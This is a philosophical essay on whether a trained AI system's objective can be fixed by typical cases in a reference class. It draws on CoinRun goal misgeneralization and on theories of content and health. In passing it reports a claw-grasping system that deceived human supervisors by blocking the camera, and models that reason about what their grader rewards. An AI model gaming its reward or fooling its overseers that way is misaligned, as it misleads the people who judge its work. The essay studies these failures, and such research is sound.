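# Whether the satisfaction conditions of a learned objective can be fixed without statistical reference classes

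## What it means for a trained system's objective to be satisfied

A goal's satisfaction condition is the state of the world in which the goal counts as fulfilled. We can often learn what would satisfy a person's goal by asking them what they want. Many AI systems also behave as if they pursued goals, but engineers don't write those goals into them line by line. They choose a task and a way of scoring performance, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until the scores are high. Several different goals may fit the resulting behaviour, and the training record may not support one over the others. Philosophers of mind have long argued over a closely related question, which is what makes a thought or desire about one thing and not another. Some of their answers rest on what is typical in a population of cases.

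*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and gradually becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to them. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

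This agent's objective might be satisfied by reaching the coin wherever it lies, by reaching the end wall, or by reaching a coin at the wall. In the third case, nothing in a level with the coin in the middle would satisfy it. Every successful training run achieved all three. The agent's run past the displaced coin is weaker evidence against the coin objective than it seems, because an agent could be pursuing the coin and fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place, a possibility that Langosco and colleagues mention.

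### Satisfaction and truth

Desires, intentions and goals have satisfaction conditions, just as beliefs and statements have truth conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains the difference by "direction of fit": a belief should conform to the world, whereas the world should conform to a desire. If there is no milk in the refrigerator, the belief that there is some is mistaken and should be given up, but nothing is wrong with the desire for some. Likewise, when an enemy stops the agent before the end of the level, the agent's objective is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

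Philosophers use "content" for what a state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that whether a belief is true or a desire is satisfied depends on its content as well as on the world. To judge whether the agent succeeded, one therefore has to know what its objective was as well as where it ended up, which anyone can see on the screen.

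The simplest rule for deriving a desire's satisfaction condition from its description is that wanting something means having a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations where that thing comes about. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue in *Getting what you want* that this rule is false. Their example is Millie, who sincerely reports that she wants to drink milk but leaves the only milk in the house alone, knowing it is spoiled. They rely on the principle that if an outcome would satisfy an agent's desire however it came about, the agent is disposed to do what she believes will produce that outcome. Millie is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, so although she wants to drink milk, she has no desire that just any milk-drinking would satisfy. Grant and Phillips-Brown call a desire's satisfaction conditions "ways-specific" when only some ways of bringing about the outcome would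 satisfy it.

The objective "a coin at the wall" is similarly restrictive, because reaching the coin satisfies it only when it happens in a certain way. That alone does not make the objective absurd. Much of the paper defends the literal truth of Millie's report against the reply that she only wants fresh milk, but that dispute does not apply to an agent that makes no reports. The inference from Millie's conduct to her desire also relies on her belief that the milk is spoiled, and an inference from the CoinRun agent's conduct would likewise depend on what it registers when it passes a coin in mid-level. Nobody has settled that independently, so its conduct could reveal either a restrictive objective or a failure to register the coin.

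### Reward, learned objective and intended objective

In reinforcement learning a reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, given the state before it, the action and the state after it. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training pushes the policy towards a higher expected return,

$$V^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots\big],$$

where $r_k$ is the number that $R$ assigns to the $k$th step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards weigh less. Nothing in the formula requires the resulting policy to represent $R$ or to aim at it. Alex Turner argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents do not, in general, seek reward. The learned objective, meaning the outcome a trained system is disposed or organised to bring about, is thus a different thing from the reward that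 shaped the system, even where the two agree. The intended objective, the outcome that the people who build or use the system want from it, is different again.

In CoinRun, the designers want the agent to get the coin, and the program rewards it for doing so. In other cases, the reward doesn't match the designers' intention. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that human supervisors rewarded for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so the supervisors rewarded it. Researchers call this reward misspecification. Goal misgeneralisation is a separate failure, in which the reward is correct but the system still competently pursues an unintended objective in new situations.

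Even where the reward is right, it matters whether "the reward" means the written rule or the points the agent received in training. In CoinRun, the rule determines whether reaching a coin in the middle of a level earns points. No training level had a coin there, so someone who knew only which outcomes had earned points, and not the rule, couldn't tell whether the reward was for reaching the coin or the wall.

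Usage varies in the field. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", and the reward function that the agent appears to optimise its "behavioural objective". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise takes the intended goal from the scoring function used in training. Identifying the intended goal this way is harmless in CoinRun but would be misleading for the claw.

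Researchers also differ over what a system needs in order to have a learned objective. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The system needs no inner representation of the goal, and several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. By that standard, the CoinRun agent had all the candidate goals throughout training, and the question of which was really its own arises only when someone wants to predict what the agent will do when the coin is moved, or to say that it has failed. Ngo and colleagues use a more demanding definition, on which a policy consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. If something inside a system works this way, one can ask what it is about.

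The gap between reward and objective is a practical concern for the largest current models. In a 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that training versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader (whatever scores their answers) will reward. OpenAI treats this reasoning as evidence that the models seek reward, but as a poor measure of it, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them. Its definition of a reward-seeker also covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek approval to protect some other objective. Turner, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, adds that even written reasoning that mentions reward is ambiguous, since different motivations can produce identical behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions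 that make reward-seeking plausible also make a range of similar objectives plausible.

The word "intended" can cause confusion. In everyday speech, it refers to what a person meant to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer's trackpad, whose function is to move the cursor because its designer or user intended it for that. Philosophers use the related word "intentional", which Franz Brentano reintroduced in the nineteenth century, for the way mental states are directed at things, as a desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate. In that sense, the "intended" object of a state is whatever the state is directed at, regardless of what anyone hoped when building the system. The term "intended objective" uses the everyday sense, whereas the content of a system's learned objective is what the system's own state is directed at.

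The designers of the CoinRun agent intended it to get the coin, but it does not follow that any state of the agent is directed at the coin. One can hold that the makers' purposes settle the content in the case of artefacts, but this thesis needs defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a theory meant to explain how directedness arises in the first place would be circular if it relied on functions that themselves depend on someone's intentions.

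### Why an account must leave room for error

A state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a day without sun. Many philosophers therefore regard the possibility of misrepresentation as essential to representation. Similarly, it must be possible for an agent to fail to achieve its objective. If whatever an agent brings about counts as its objective, then an agent that falls into a pit has achieved its objective, and no agent can ever fail.

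The problem is clearest in the crude causal theory of content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a type of inner state stands for the presence of a certain kind of thing exactly when every occurrence of the state is caused by a thing of that kind. Suppose that cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat, and that one day a small fox causes it. We would naturally say that Joan is mistaken, but the theory implies that she is right. Since foxes can also cause the state, it must mean something like "a cat or a small fox is present". Any other apparent error would widen the content in the same way, so the theory leaves no room for error. Following Jerry Fodor, philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The same problem would arise for the CoinRun agent. Suppose that an inner state became active near the coin in every training level and now becomes active at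 a bare wall. On the crude causal theory, its content is "coin or wall", so the agent has not misread anything.

A similar difficulty arises for desires. Bertrand Russell held in the 1920s that a creature desires whatever ends its restless activity. A hungry animal is restless until it finds food, so it wants food. Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, sets this view against Ludwig Wittgenstein's reply. If I want an apple and someone takes away my appetite by punching me in the stomach, then on Russell's account I wanted the punch. A power cut is the counterpart for an artificial agent, since it stops its running as surely as the coin does.

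Baumann's diagnosis is that Russell ran together what fulfils a desire and what quiets it. Annie may eat the ham sandwich she wanted and still be hungry, or be perfectly content after a cheese sandwich she had not wanted. (Baumann reserves "satisfaction condition" for what quiets a desire and calls the other thing its "fulfilment condition". Most of the literature uses "satisfaction condition" for what Baumann calls fulfilment, and that is the sense that matters for learned objectives.)

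Jamie Whyte proposed a repair that closely resembles reinforcement learning. In the reconstruction given in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006), an outcome G is the satisfaction condition of a desire D if D causes some action, the action causes G, G extinguishes D, and this extinction makes D more likely to cause the same action in future. Drinking sour milk can extinguish a desire for food, but it won't make anyone more likely to go to the refrigerator next time. This last condition rules out the punch and the power cut. It is less clear that it separates the coin from the wall, because arriving at a place that had both ended each successful run and strengthened the habit of running right.

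A defender of Whyte could answer that only the coin triggered the reward, and that a bare wall would have triggered none. This answer is attractive because it relies on a causal fact about the training set-up and involves no frequency. But it also implies that an agent that reliably runs past coins has the coin as its objective, which some will take as a refutation.

Whyte's account also does not directly cover desires such as the desire to be cremated, which cannot reinforce anything because the person who has them no longer exists when they are fulfilled. Whyte proposed using the desires already dealt with to fix what certain beliefs mean, and then using those beliefs to fix the satisfaction conditions of the remaining desires. Chandler shows that this fails, because fixing what a belief means in this way requires the satisfaction conditions of all the desires it can combine with, including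 the ones still in question.

Another repair specifies circumstances in which only the right causes can produce a state, and takes the state's content to be whatever can cause it there. Joan's mistake falls outside those circumstances, so it doesn't affect the content. These circumstances are hard to specify without simply saying "the ones in which only cats cause it". Some philosophers appeal to the conditions under which a mechanism performs its proper function, meaning the effect for which natural selection or a similar process retained it. A more direct suggestion is that the right circumstances are the usual ones, but this requires specifying the population in which they are usual.

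### Populations, training distributions and distinguishing cases

A reference class is the population over which one computes a frequency, an average or a standard of typicality. A single case belongs to many reference classes. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which have different death rates. In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek stated the problem in general form. It arises whenever we want to assign a probability to a single proposition that we can classify in various ways, and the probability changes with the classification. Hájek argued that this affects the main rival interpretations of probability as well as the view that probabilities are frequencies. More data will not solve the problem, because data give frequencies within groups and somebody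 has to choose the group.

The same analysis applies to the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent reaches the coin in 980 of 1,000 levels where the coin is at the wall, and in 30 of 100 levels where it is elsewhere. Its success rate is 98% in the first class, 30% in the second and about 92% overall. If the objective is whatever the agent typically achieves, then "the coin" fits very well or rather badly as the objective, depending on which levels are counted.

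The most readily available reference class is the training distribution, meaning the situations that arise in training and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a change in those situations or their frequencies between training and later use. According to Shah and colleagues, a shift matters because two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data but behave differently on new data, and which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance.

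For objectives, the cases that matter are those in which two candidates call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise definition. Let $R$ be the true goal, $\tilde R$ a proxy for it, and $\theta$ a level of the game. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

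$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is distinguishing, to degree $C$, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a return on the true goal that is more than $C$ below the best achievable. When the coin is beside the wall, the best routes to the wall are also the best routes to the coin. When the coin is on a ledge in the middle of the level, an agent can go straight to the wall and miss the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let $\alpha$ be the probability of a distinguishing level in training and $\beta$ the larger probability in deployment. They are mainly interested in cases where $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. In the basic CoinRun experiment, $\alpha$ was exactly 0.

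Frequencies enter these definitions only with $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Whether a given level distinguishes the coin from the wall depends on that level and the two reward functions, and it would be just as distinguishing if it occurred once in a million levels or never. However, the definitions take as given both goals and which of them is the true one. They identify where the candidate goals differ, but not which one the agent has.

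A level that distinguishes some candidate objectives may not distinguish others. If the only coin is in the middle of the level, an agent that seeks a coin at the wall cannot achieve its objective, so all behaviour is equally good for it, including running to the bare wall. An agent that seeks only the wall would run there too. To tell the two apart, we would need a level with a coin at one wall and no coin at another.

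Frequencies affect how a trained agent develops, since training rewards what works on average across many levels. They are also evidence about what the agent will do. Neither fact shows that frequencies are part of what makes an objective the agent's own, just as a doctor's reliance on survey data doesn't show that an illness consists in a statistic. The disputed claim is that an outcome would satisfy the agent partly because it is typical in some population. To assess that claim, we need to ask which facts select one satisfaction condition from the candidates that fit the agent's training, and whether a frequency in a chosen population must be one of them.

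## The view that typical cases fix the satisfaction condition

On the statistical view, at least one of these facts is a frequency. In the simplest version, the outcome that satisfies a system's objective is the one the system typically brings about in a stated class of situations.

The view has several advantages. Anyone who can run a system can measure what it typically does, whereas an account based on a history of selection needs records that may no longer exist. A company that downloads a trained network may know little about its training, but it can run the network on ten thousand test cases and count the results. If two networks have identical parameters, the statistical view gives them the same objective as long as we judge both in the same class. A historical account might give them different objectives, which is odd for two programs that nobody could tell apart by examining or running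 them. Engineers already take roughly the statistical approach when they describe a system by its success rate on a set of tests and call the exceptions errors. The view also allows for error, because an occasional fall into a pit doesn't change what the agent typically achieves.

The view combines ideas from two older debates, one over what signs and perceptions carry information about and the other over what makes an organ healthy.

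### Reliable causes under good conditions

A tree usually adds one ring a year, so a stump with twelve rings normally comes from a twelve-year-old tree. In a season of very bad weather the tree may add no ring, which makes the count too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to explain Dennis Stampe's 1977 proposal that a state represents whatever would cause it under good conditions, which he called "fidelity conditions". If something else causes the state in bad conditions, the state misrepresents, as Joan's belief does if she saw the fox in dim light. Hallucinogenic drugs and electrodes in the brain can also cause a state, but the state doesn't represent them because they wouldn't cause it under good conditions.

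Normal conditions do not exclude some other unwanted causes. Even in perfect light, a dog causes someone to think of a dog by way of an image on the retina, so the image is also a cause of the thought. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can also make a person think of a dog under normal conditions. Jerry Fodor raised two further difficulties. If only dogs cause the state in good light, its content might be "dog in good light" rather than "dog". And even if the state does mean "dog" in good light, someone has to explain why it still means that in the dark. A defender of Stampe can answer this last point more easily than the others, by saying that good conditions fix the content of a type of state and that every instance of the type has that content, wherever it occurs.

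Stampe's account is statistical only if "good" or "normal" conditions are the usual ones, and he also appealed to the function of whatever produces the representation. On the statistical reading, we have to say where and when the conditions are usual. If drought prevents growth in one year out of three in a valley, a year without a ring is fairly common for trees there but unusual for trees in general. The CoinRun agent raises the same issue. If normal conditions are those of its training levels, appealing to them cannot exclude the wall, because every training level has a wall beside the coin.

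### Indication and the magnetic bacteria

Fred Dretske set a much stricter standard. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, identified the information in a signal with the condition at its source on which the signal's properties depend in a lawful way. In the later version of his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an event of type $R$ indicates a state of affairs of type $C$ if and only if $C$ in fact obtains and

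$$P(C\mid R)=1,$$

assuming that certain "channel conditions" hold. These are background conditions that we may treat as fixed. Dretske's examples for a doorbell, according to Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, were that the wires are intact and that no demon is pressing the button.

Dretske's original 1981 definition made the probability depend on what the receiver already knows. Someone who learns that John is neither at the gym nor at the office can work out exactly where he is if they know that the bar is the only other possibility, but learns much less if they don't. But knowledge is itself a state with content, so a theory that aims to explain content cannot start from knowledge, and Dretske had to remove it from the definition.

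A state indicates $C$ only if $C$ obtains, so indication can never be mistaken. To allow for error, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a representation is a state whose function is to indicate something, which it may fail to do. He tested the proposal on ocean bacteria that cannot survive in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them align with magnetic north, which steers them down towards the oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it up into oxygen-rich water and die.

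Whether this is misrepresentation depends on how we describe the magnets' function. The bar magnet has caused an error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, since the bar magnet really did change that field. A second sense organ would not settle the matter. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by detecting dim light, we could say that their inner state indicates "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske argued in 1986 that a creature's state is determinately about a distant thing only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, which would be hard to accept because it appears to rule out error in any innate sense.

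The relevant class enters Dretske's theory through the channel conditions. The magnetic field is a guide to oxygen-free water only in certain parts of the ocean, and it is a perfect guide there only if we count the absence of bar magnets as a channel condition. We could make the probability equal one for almost any signal by treating every source of exceptions this way, so the definition needs a principled limit on channel conditions. Dretske had lawful regularities in mind, not counts of cases. He later (1988) required only that some condition, lawful or otherwise, explain why the correlation persists.

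Scarantino's main objection is that hardly any useful signal meets the standard. Children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, and this is too ordinary to exclude as Dretske excluded the demon. The probability that a visitor is at the door, given that the bell has rung, is therefore below one, so on Dretske's definition the bell never indicates a visitor.

### Making something more likely

Several philosophers responded by lowering the standard from certainty to a difference in probability. The best-known version is Nicholas Shea's definition of correlational information, from 2007. A state $R$ carries the information that a condition $C$ obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason within some region of space and time $D$,

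$$P(C\mid R)>P(C\mid \text{not-}R).$$

The requirement of a common natural reason, such as a causal link, excludes accidental correlations, which Shea regarded as useless for explanation.

This differs from merely occurring together. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, separates the two with simple figures, which we can apply to a dog's barks and visitors to the house. Suppose a visitor arrives on 20% of the occasions when the dog barks. If nobody ever arrives without the dog barking, a bark raises the chance of a visitor from zero to 20% and so carries information about visitors, even though most barks are false alarms. If visitors also arrive on 20% of the occasions when the dog is silent, a bark makes no difference to the chance of a visitor and carries no such information. The same is true at a busier house where the figure is 70% in both cases,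 even though visitors accompany most of the barks there.

Suppose now that some inner state of the CoinRun agent tends to become active near the end of a level. We sample 1,000 moments from training, with invented numbers:

| | Coin and end wall both in view | Neither in view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| State inactive | 10 | 890 | 900 |

The chance that the coin is in view is 90% when the state is active and about 1% when it is inactive. The state therefore carries much information about the coin, and the ten moments when it is active with no coin in view could plausibly be errors. But the figures for the wall are the same. On Shea's definition, a state carries information about everything whose probability it raises, so this one carries information about the coin, the wall and the coin at the wall.

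We could try to choose among them by strength. Dan Lloyd's theory starts from the idea that a state represents whatever is most probable given that state. Scarantino measures how much information a signal $r$ carries about a particular state of affairs $s$ by

$$\log_2\frac{P(s\mid r)}{P(s)}.$$

In the example, the coin is in view in 100 of the 1,000 moments, so the measure is $\log_2(0.9/0.1)$, or about 3.2 bits. The value for the wall is the same. As long as the two always appear together, no measure that uses only these frequencies can distinguish them.

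The tie disappears if $D$ includes levels where the coin is elsewhere, but the definition does not specify how large $D$ should be. Shea held that the chances in his definition are objective, not merely frequencies, but the definition still needs $D$ because an objective chance may also differ from one region to another. He was developing Ruth Millikan's earlier account of natural signs, which she later moved away from, partly because of trouble with reference classes. Shea did not mean the definition to settle content by itself. He added it to an account that also requires a history of selection, and his fuller 2018 theory also relies on functions.

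Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, use almost the same inequality but omit the common natural reason. On their account, spots carry information about measles because patients with spots are more likely to have measles than patients without them. Strictly, the spots carry the information that the patient probably has measles, and they carry it even if the patient turns out to have mumps. Likewise, when a standard doorbell rings in standard conditions, it carries the information that a visitor is probably there, even if a child rang it and has already fled.

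This is a sensible account of evidence, but it only partly solves the problem of error. If the content is "probably a visitor", it is correct even though the doorstep is empty. To say that someone who opens the door has made a mistake, we need the stronger content "a visitor is there", which the inequality does not establish. Scarantino and Piccinini do not claim that it does. They treat representation as a different kind of information, one that can be false and still needs its own explanation.

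Their version also needs a class, because a correlation counts only if users can rely on it across some range of future and hypothetical circumstances. In Stegmann's example, footprints in a forest raise the probability of quails by 94%. If the forest also had many pheasants, whose feet are indistinguishable from quails' feet, the increase would be only 54%. How much the footprints raise the probability of quails therefore depends on whether the range includes forests with pheasants. In Scarantino's later theory, a set of background data serves the same purpose, since all the probabilities are relative to it.

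### Normal function as typical function

These theories concern what a state responds to, whereas an objective concerns what a system brings about. A statistical account of objectives therefore also needs a standard for results, and the philosophy of medicine has a well-developed one. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) argued that health is normal functioning, where "normal" is a statistical term and "functioning" a biological one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, this is the most influential position among philosophers who hold that disease is a matter of biological fact and not only of human values. Boorse was still defending it in 2014.

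His definition starts with a reference class, which for medical purposes is "an age group of a sex of a species". A normal function of a part is its typical contribution, in members of that class, to their own survival and reproduction. A member is healthy if each of its parts is ready to perform all its normal functions, on typical occasions, with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

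On this view, a part's function depends on what it typically does. If a squirrel escaped being run over because its tail caught in a crack on the way to the road, protection from cars would not thereby become a function of squirrels' tails. The function of the lens in the human eye is to focus light on the retina, even though some people have cataracts. Seeing worse at night than cats do does not make us ill. An inability to make insulin is a disease and an inability to make vitamin C is not, because people typically make insulin and do not make vitamin C. A part can also be defective when it is not in use. A haemophiliac whom others protect from every injury still has a disease, because his blood would not clot if he were cut.

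Boorse divided his reference classes by age and sex because the typical design of a body varies with both, most obviously in butterflies, whose young are caterpillars. He acknowledged that the cut-off for typical efficiency can only be conventional, but thought this rarely mattered, since most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. Elselijn Kingma later objected that the choice of classes presupposes a distinction between health and disease.

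Conditions that affect almost everyone are a problem for Boorse. Medical texts list tooth decay and hardening of the arteries as diseases, although nearly everyone has them. He could deal with some of these conditions by requiring every part to work normally at its own location, so that a hole in one particular tooth still counts as a defect. This does not work for lung irritation from polluted air, which is spread evenly through the whole population, so he suggested an extra clause under which any limit on function caused by the environment is a disease. The clause may be reasonable, but it is not statistical, and accepting it means granting that what is typical of a class can sometimes be a defect.

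### From organs to objectives

Boorse's medical theory is relevant to objectives because he defined a function as a contribution to a goal. Organisms have goals, in his sense, because they are disposed to adjust their behaviour to environmental changes in ways that lead to a constant result. An agent that jumps over some obstacles, goes round others and still reaches the end of the level meets this description.

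We can combine this with the idea of raising a probability. Let $K$ be a class of situations, and let the baseline be some simple alternative to the trained system, such as a program that presses buttons at random. An outcome $O$ then satisfies the system's objective if the system adjusts its behaviour so as to reach $O$ when circumstances in $K$ vary, and if

$$P_K(O\mid\text{system})\geq\tau \quad\text{and}\quad P_K(O\mid\text{system})>P_K(O\mid\text{baseline}),$$

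where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. Suppose that the trained agent reaches the coin in 980 of 1,000 levels and the random program does so in 20. Reaching the coin passes both numerical tests at a threshold of 90%. The game's clock advances in all 1,000 levels, which is more typical still, but it does so for the random program too, so making the clock advance is not an objective.

Boorse compared one organism with many others, whereas for a trained system the reference class $K$ is usually a set of situations that a single system meets. One could also compare many agents from separate training runs. If nearly all of those agents ran past a displaced coin, doing so would be typical of the population. By Boorse's standard it would not be a defect, just as our inability to see like cats is not a defect.

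Machine learning usually takes the training distribution as $K$. Training aims to maximise an average score over it,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\left[V^R(\pi;\theta)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of training levels. Researchers commonly test the result first on fresh levels drawn from the same distribution, and they describe anything else as "out of distribution". This language already treats the training situations as the normal ones.

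There are good reasons to use the training distribution. It is often large and well documented, and nobody selects it afterwards to get a particular verdict about the agent's objective. It also shaped the system, much as past environments shaped the typical design of a species. But using it brings back some of the history that the statistical view was supposed to avoid, since which situations occurred in training is a fact about the past. The company that downloaded its network may have no way of finding out what they were. If it counts results on its own test cases instead, it can measure everything it needs, but it must justify its choice of tests.

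Even with complete records, the training distribution does not select a single objective for the CoinRun agent, because the agent's success rate there is the same for all three candidates. Boorse noticed a similar problem in biology. On the analysis of goals he adopted, if reaching one goal always causes a second result within the relevant range of circumstances, the organism is directed at that result too. Most behaviour therefore serves the survival of the individual, the species and the genes at once. He concluded that the highest goals of organisms are to some extent indeterminate and that biologists must choose among them according to their interests. Physiologists choose individual survival and reproduction. An engineer could choose between the coin and the wall in the same way, but the choice would depend on what the engineer cares about, not on anything measured in the agent.

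A few levels with a displaced coin would break the tie, but only slightly. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 training levels had the coin away from the wall, and the trained agent still runs to the wall in all 20, picking up the coin by chance in 6 of them. It reaches both the coin and the wall in 960 of the other 980 levels. Its overall success rate is then 98.0% for the wall and 96.6% for the coin, so both outcomes pass a threshold of 95%. The difference is small because the 20 levels that best distinguish the two objectives make up only 2% of the average.

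## How the answer changes with the choice of reference class

To measure what a system typically achieves, someone has to choose which situations to count. If some fact about the system or its surroundings fixed the right reference class, the statistical view could give a single answer. Philosophers of medicine have argued for almost twenty years over whether anything fixes the reference classes in Boorse's theory of health, and much of that argument also applies to trained systems.

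### Kingma's argument about health

*What is it to be healthy?* (Kingma 2007) shows that Boorse's theory of health needs reference classes. A level of testosterone that is ordinary in men is usually a sign of disease in a woman, and a single standard for the whole species would miss this difference. But not every class is suitable. If heavy drinkers had their own class, their damaged livers would be typical of it, and they would count as healthy under the theory. Being healthy therefore means functioning normally relative to an "appropriate" class, and Boorse has to explain which classes are appropriate. He cannot reject the drinkers' class on the grounds that their livers are diseased, since disease is what he is trying to define. He also cannot just list the appropriate classes, because he claims that empirical facts alone determine who is healthy.

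Boorse described a reference class as "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", but Kingma argues that none of the key words in this definition determines which classes qualify. "Natural" might mean occurring in nature, but classes of people who share a disease also occur in nature. It might mean common, but short-sightedness is very common, and queen bees, which surely deserve a class, are rare. It might mean that the class is a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. The definition would then require men to form a natural kind and people with Down's syndrome not to, although a genetic structure produces recognisable features in both groups.

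The word "uniform" doesn't exclude people with a disease from forming a reference class either, because people with a genetic syndrome often resemble one another closely, which is how doctors recognise it. If "design" means what is genetically determined, it includes Huntington's disease, which is as genetic as being male, and excludes the sex of some animals, which acquire it during life. Defining design as the traits that natural selection maintains would include sickle-cell anaemia, and Boorse in any case denied that evolution is relevant to function and health.

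Kingma then imagines a rival theory that is like Boorse's but also divides people by sexual orientation. Boorse's theory classes homosexuality as a disease because it interferes with reproductive functioning that is typical of men as a whole. (Boorse accepted this verdict, but denied that it makes homosexuality bad or in need of treatment.) The rival theory classes it as normal because it is typical of homosexual people. The two theories do not differ on any fact about anyone's body. We would have to know which theory is right to know whether homosexuality is a disease, and Kingma argues that no empirical fact determines which one is. On her argument, Boorse can claim only that the facts determine who is healthy once somebody has fixed the classes.

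Jakub Wiśniewski proposed admitting as reference classes only natural classes whose shared features do not reduce their members' prospects of survival and reproduction below the species average. Kingma (2012) replied in *A note on being healthy* that this would exclude men, because they die at higher rates than women in nearly all societies.

The same questions arise for the training levels of the CoinRun agent. They are a natural class because they really occurred, but so are the training levels with many enemies. They are uniform because one program generated them, but a subset that shares some further feature is more uniform. Appealing to design looks more promising here than in biology, since somebody did design the training levels. But if that is the reason for using them, the designers' purposes determine the class, and the statistical view depends on a different theory.

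### Werkhoven's replies

Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, answers the charge of circularity by separating what a definition means from how someone justifies it. A reader can understand "statistically typical for men of this age" without knowing what a disease is. Philosophers normally justify a definition by its fit with agreed cases, as when a theorist of causation starts from clear examples of causes and effects. This reply shows that the definition is not circular. But if we justify a theory's reference classes by their fit with agreed cases, the theory has little authority over disputed cases, such as the one Kingma chose.

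Werkhoven also denies that values determine which conditions are diseases. People may welcome a disease, as they might have welcomed cowpox during a smallpox epidemic, and they may dislike conditions that are not diseases, such as shortness. This is persuasive against the view that a disease is whatever people disvalue. It is less helpful to a statistical theory of objectives, where the difficulty is that someone has to choose a reference class at all. Even if an engineer chooses one merely for convenience, the agent has not determined that choice.

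In his third reply, Werkhoven compares theories by their simplicity and their fit with clear cases. Boorse's theory does better on both than a rival with an extra reference class for short-sighted people. Werkhoven accepts that these criteria may not decide between theories that differ over a single contested condition, so he adds a rule that a condition cannot define a reference class if it makes sense to ask whether it is a disease. Answering that question requires comparing people who have the condition with people who don't. The rule excludes sexual orientation as a reference class. It allows species and sex, he argues, because it is odd to ask whether being a parrot or a hen is healthy. He admits that people can in a sense ask this about age, but says that they typically don't.

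The admission matters more than he allows. Some doctors argue that ageing is a disease, and Boorse himself thought science might not have settled whether old age is a proper stage of human life. If the rule excludes age, Boorse loses a reference class that his theory needs. If it keeps age because people seldom ask the question, then what the theory counts as disease depends partly on which questions people find odd.

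The rule also works badly for the CoinRun agent. Suppose we want to know whether running past a displaced coin is a failure. By analogy with short-sightedness, we must pool the levels with displaced coins with all the others. But these are the levels that distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall, and if they are rare, they barely affect the pooled average.

Werkhoven's appeal to agreed cases is also weaker here, because there is no set of agreed verdicts about learned objectives comparable to the many diseases doctors agree about. Everyone may accept that an agent has failed when it falls into a pit, but it would have failed whether its objective was the coin, the wall or a coin at the wall, so the case doesn't show which objective it had.

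### Bone density in adults and children

Werkhoven holds that species, sex and age are the only reference classes that adequately capture health. Boorse maintained that medicine already has a single concept of health, and that the rival concepts exist only in the minds of philosophers. Both claims can be tested against medical practice.

*Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (Binney, 2022) examines how doctors define osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones that makes them break easily. In 1994 the World Health Organization set the diagnostic threshold for older women at 2.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread around the average) below the average bone density of young women. By 2007 the organization was also applying a young female standard to men aged 50 and over, using American survey data on white women in their twenties.

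Osteoporosis is diagnosed when bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man of 70 has a bone density of 0.58 grams per square centimetre. Young women average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so he is about 2.3 standard deviations below their average and does not have osteoporosis on that comparison. Young men average 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so he is 2.7 below their average and does have it. If men his own age average 0.75, also with a standard deviation of 0.13, he is only 1.3 below their average, which is ordinary.

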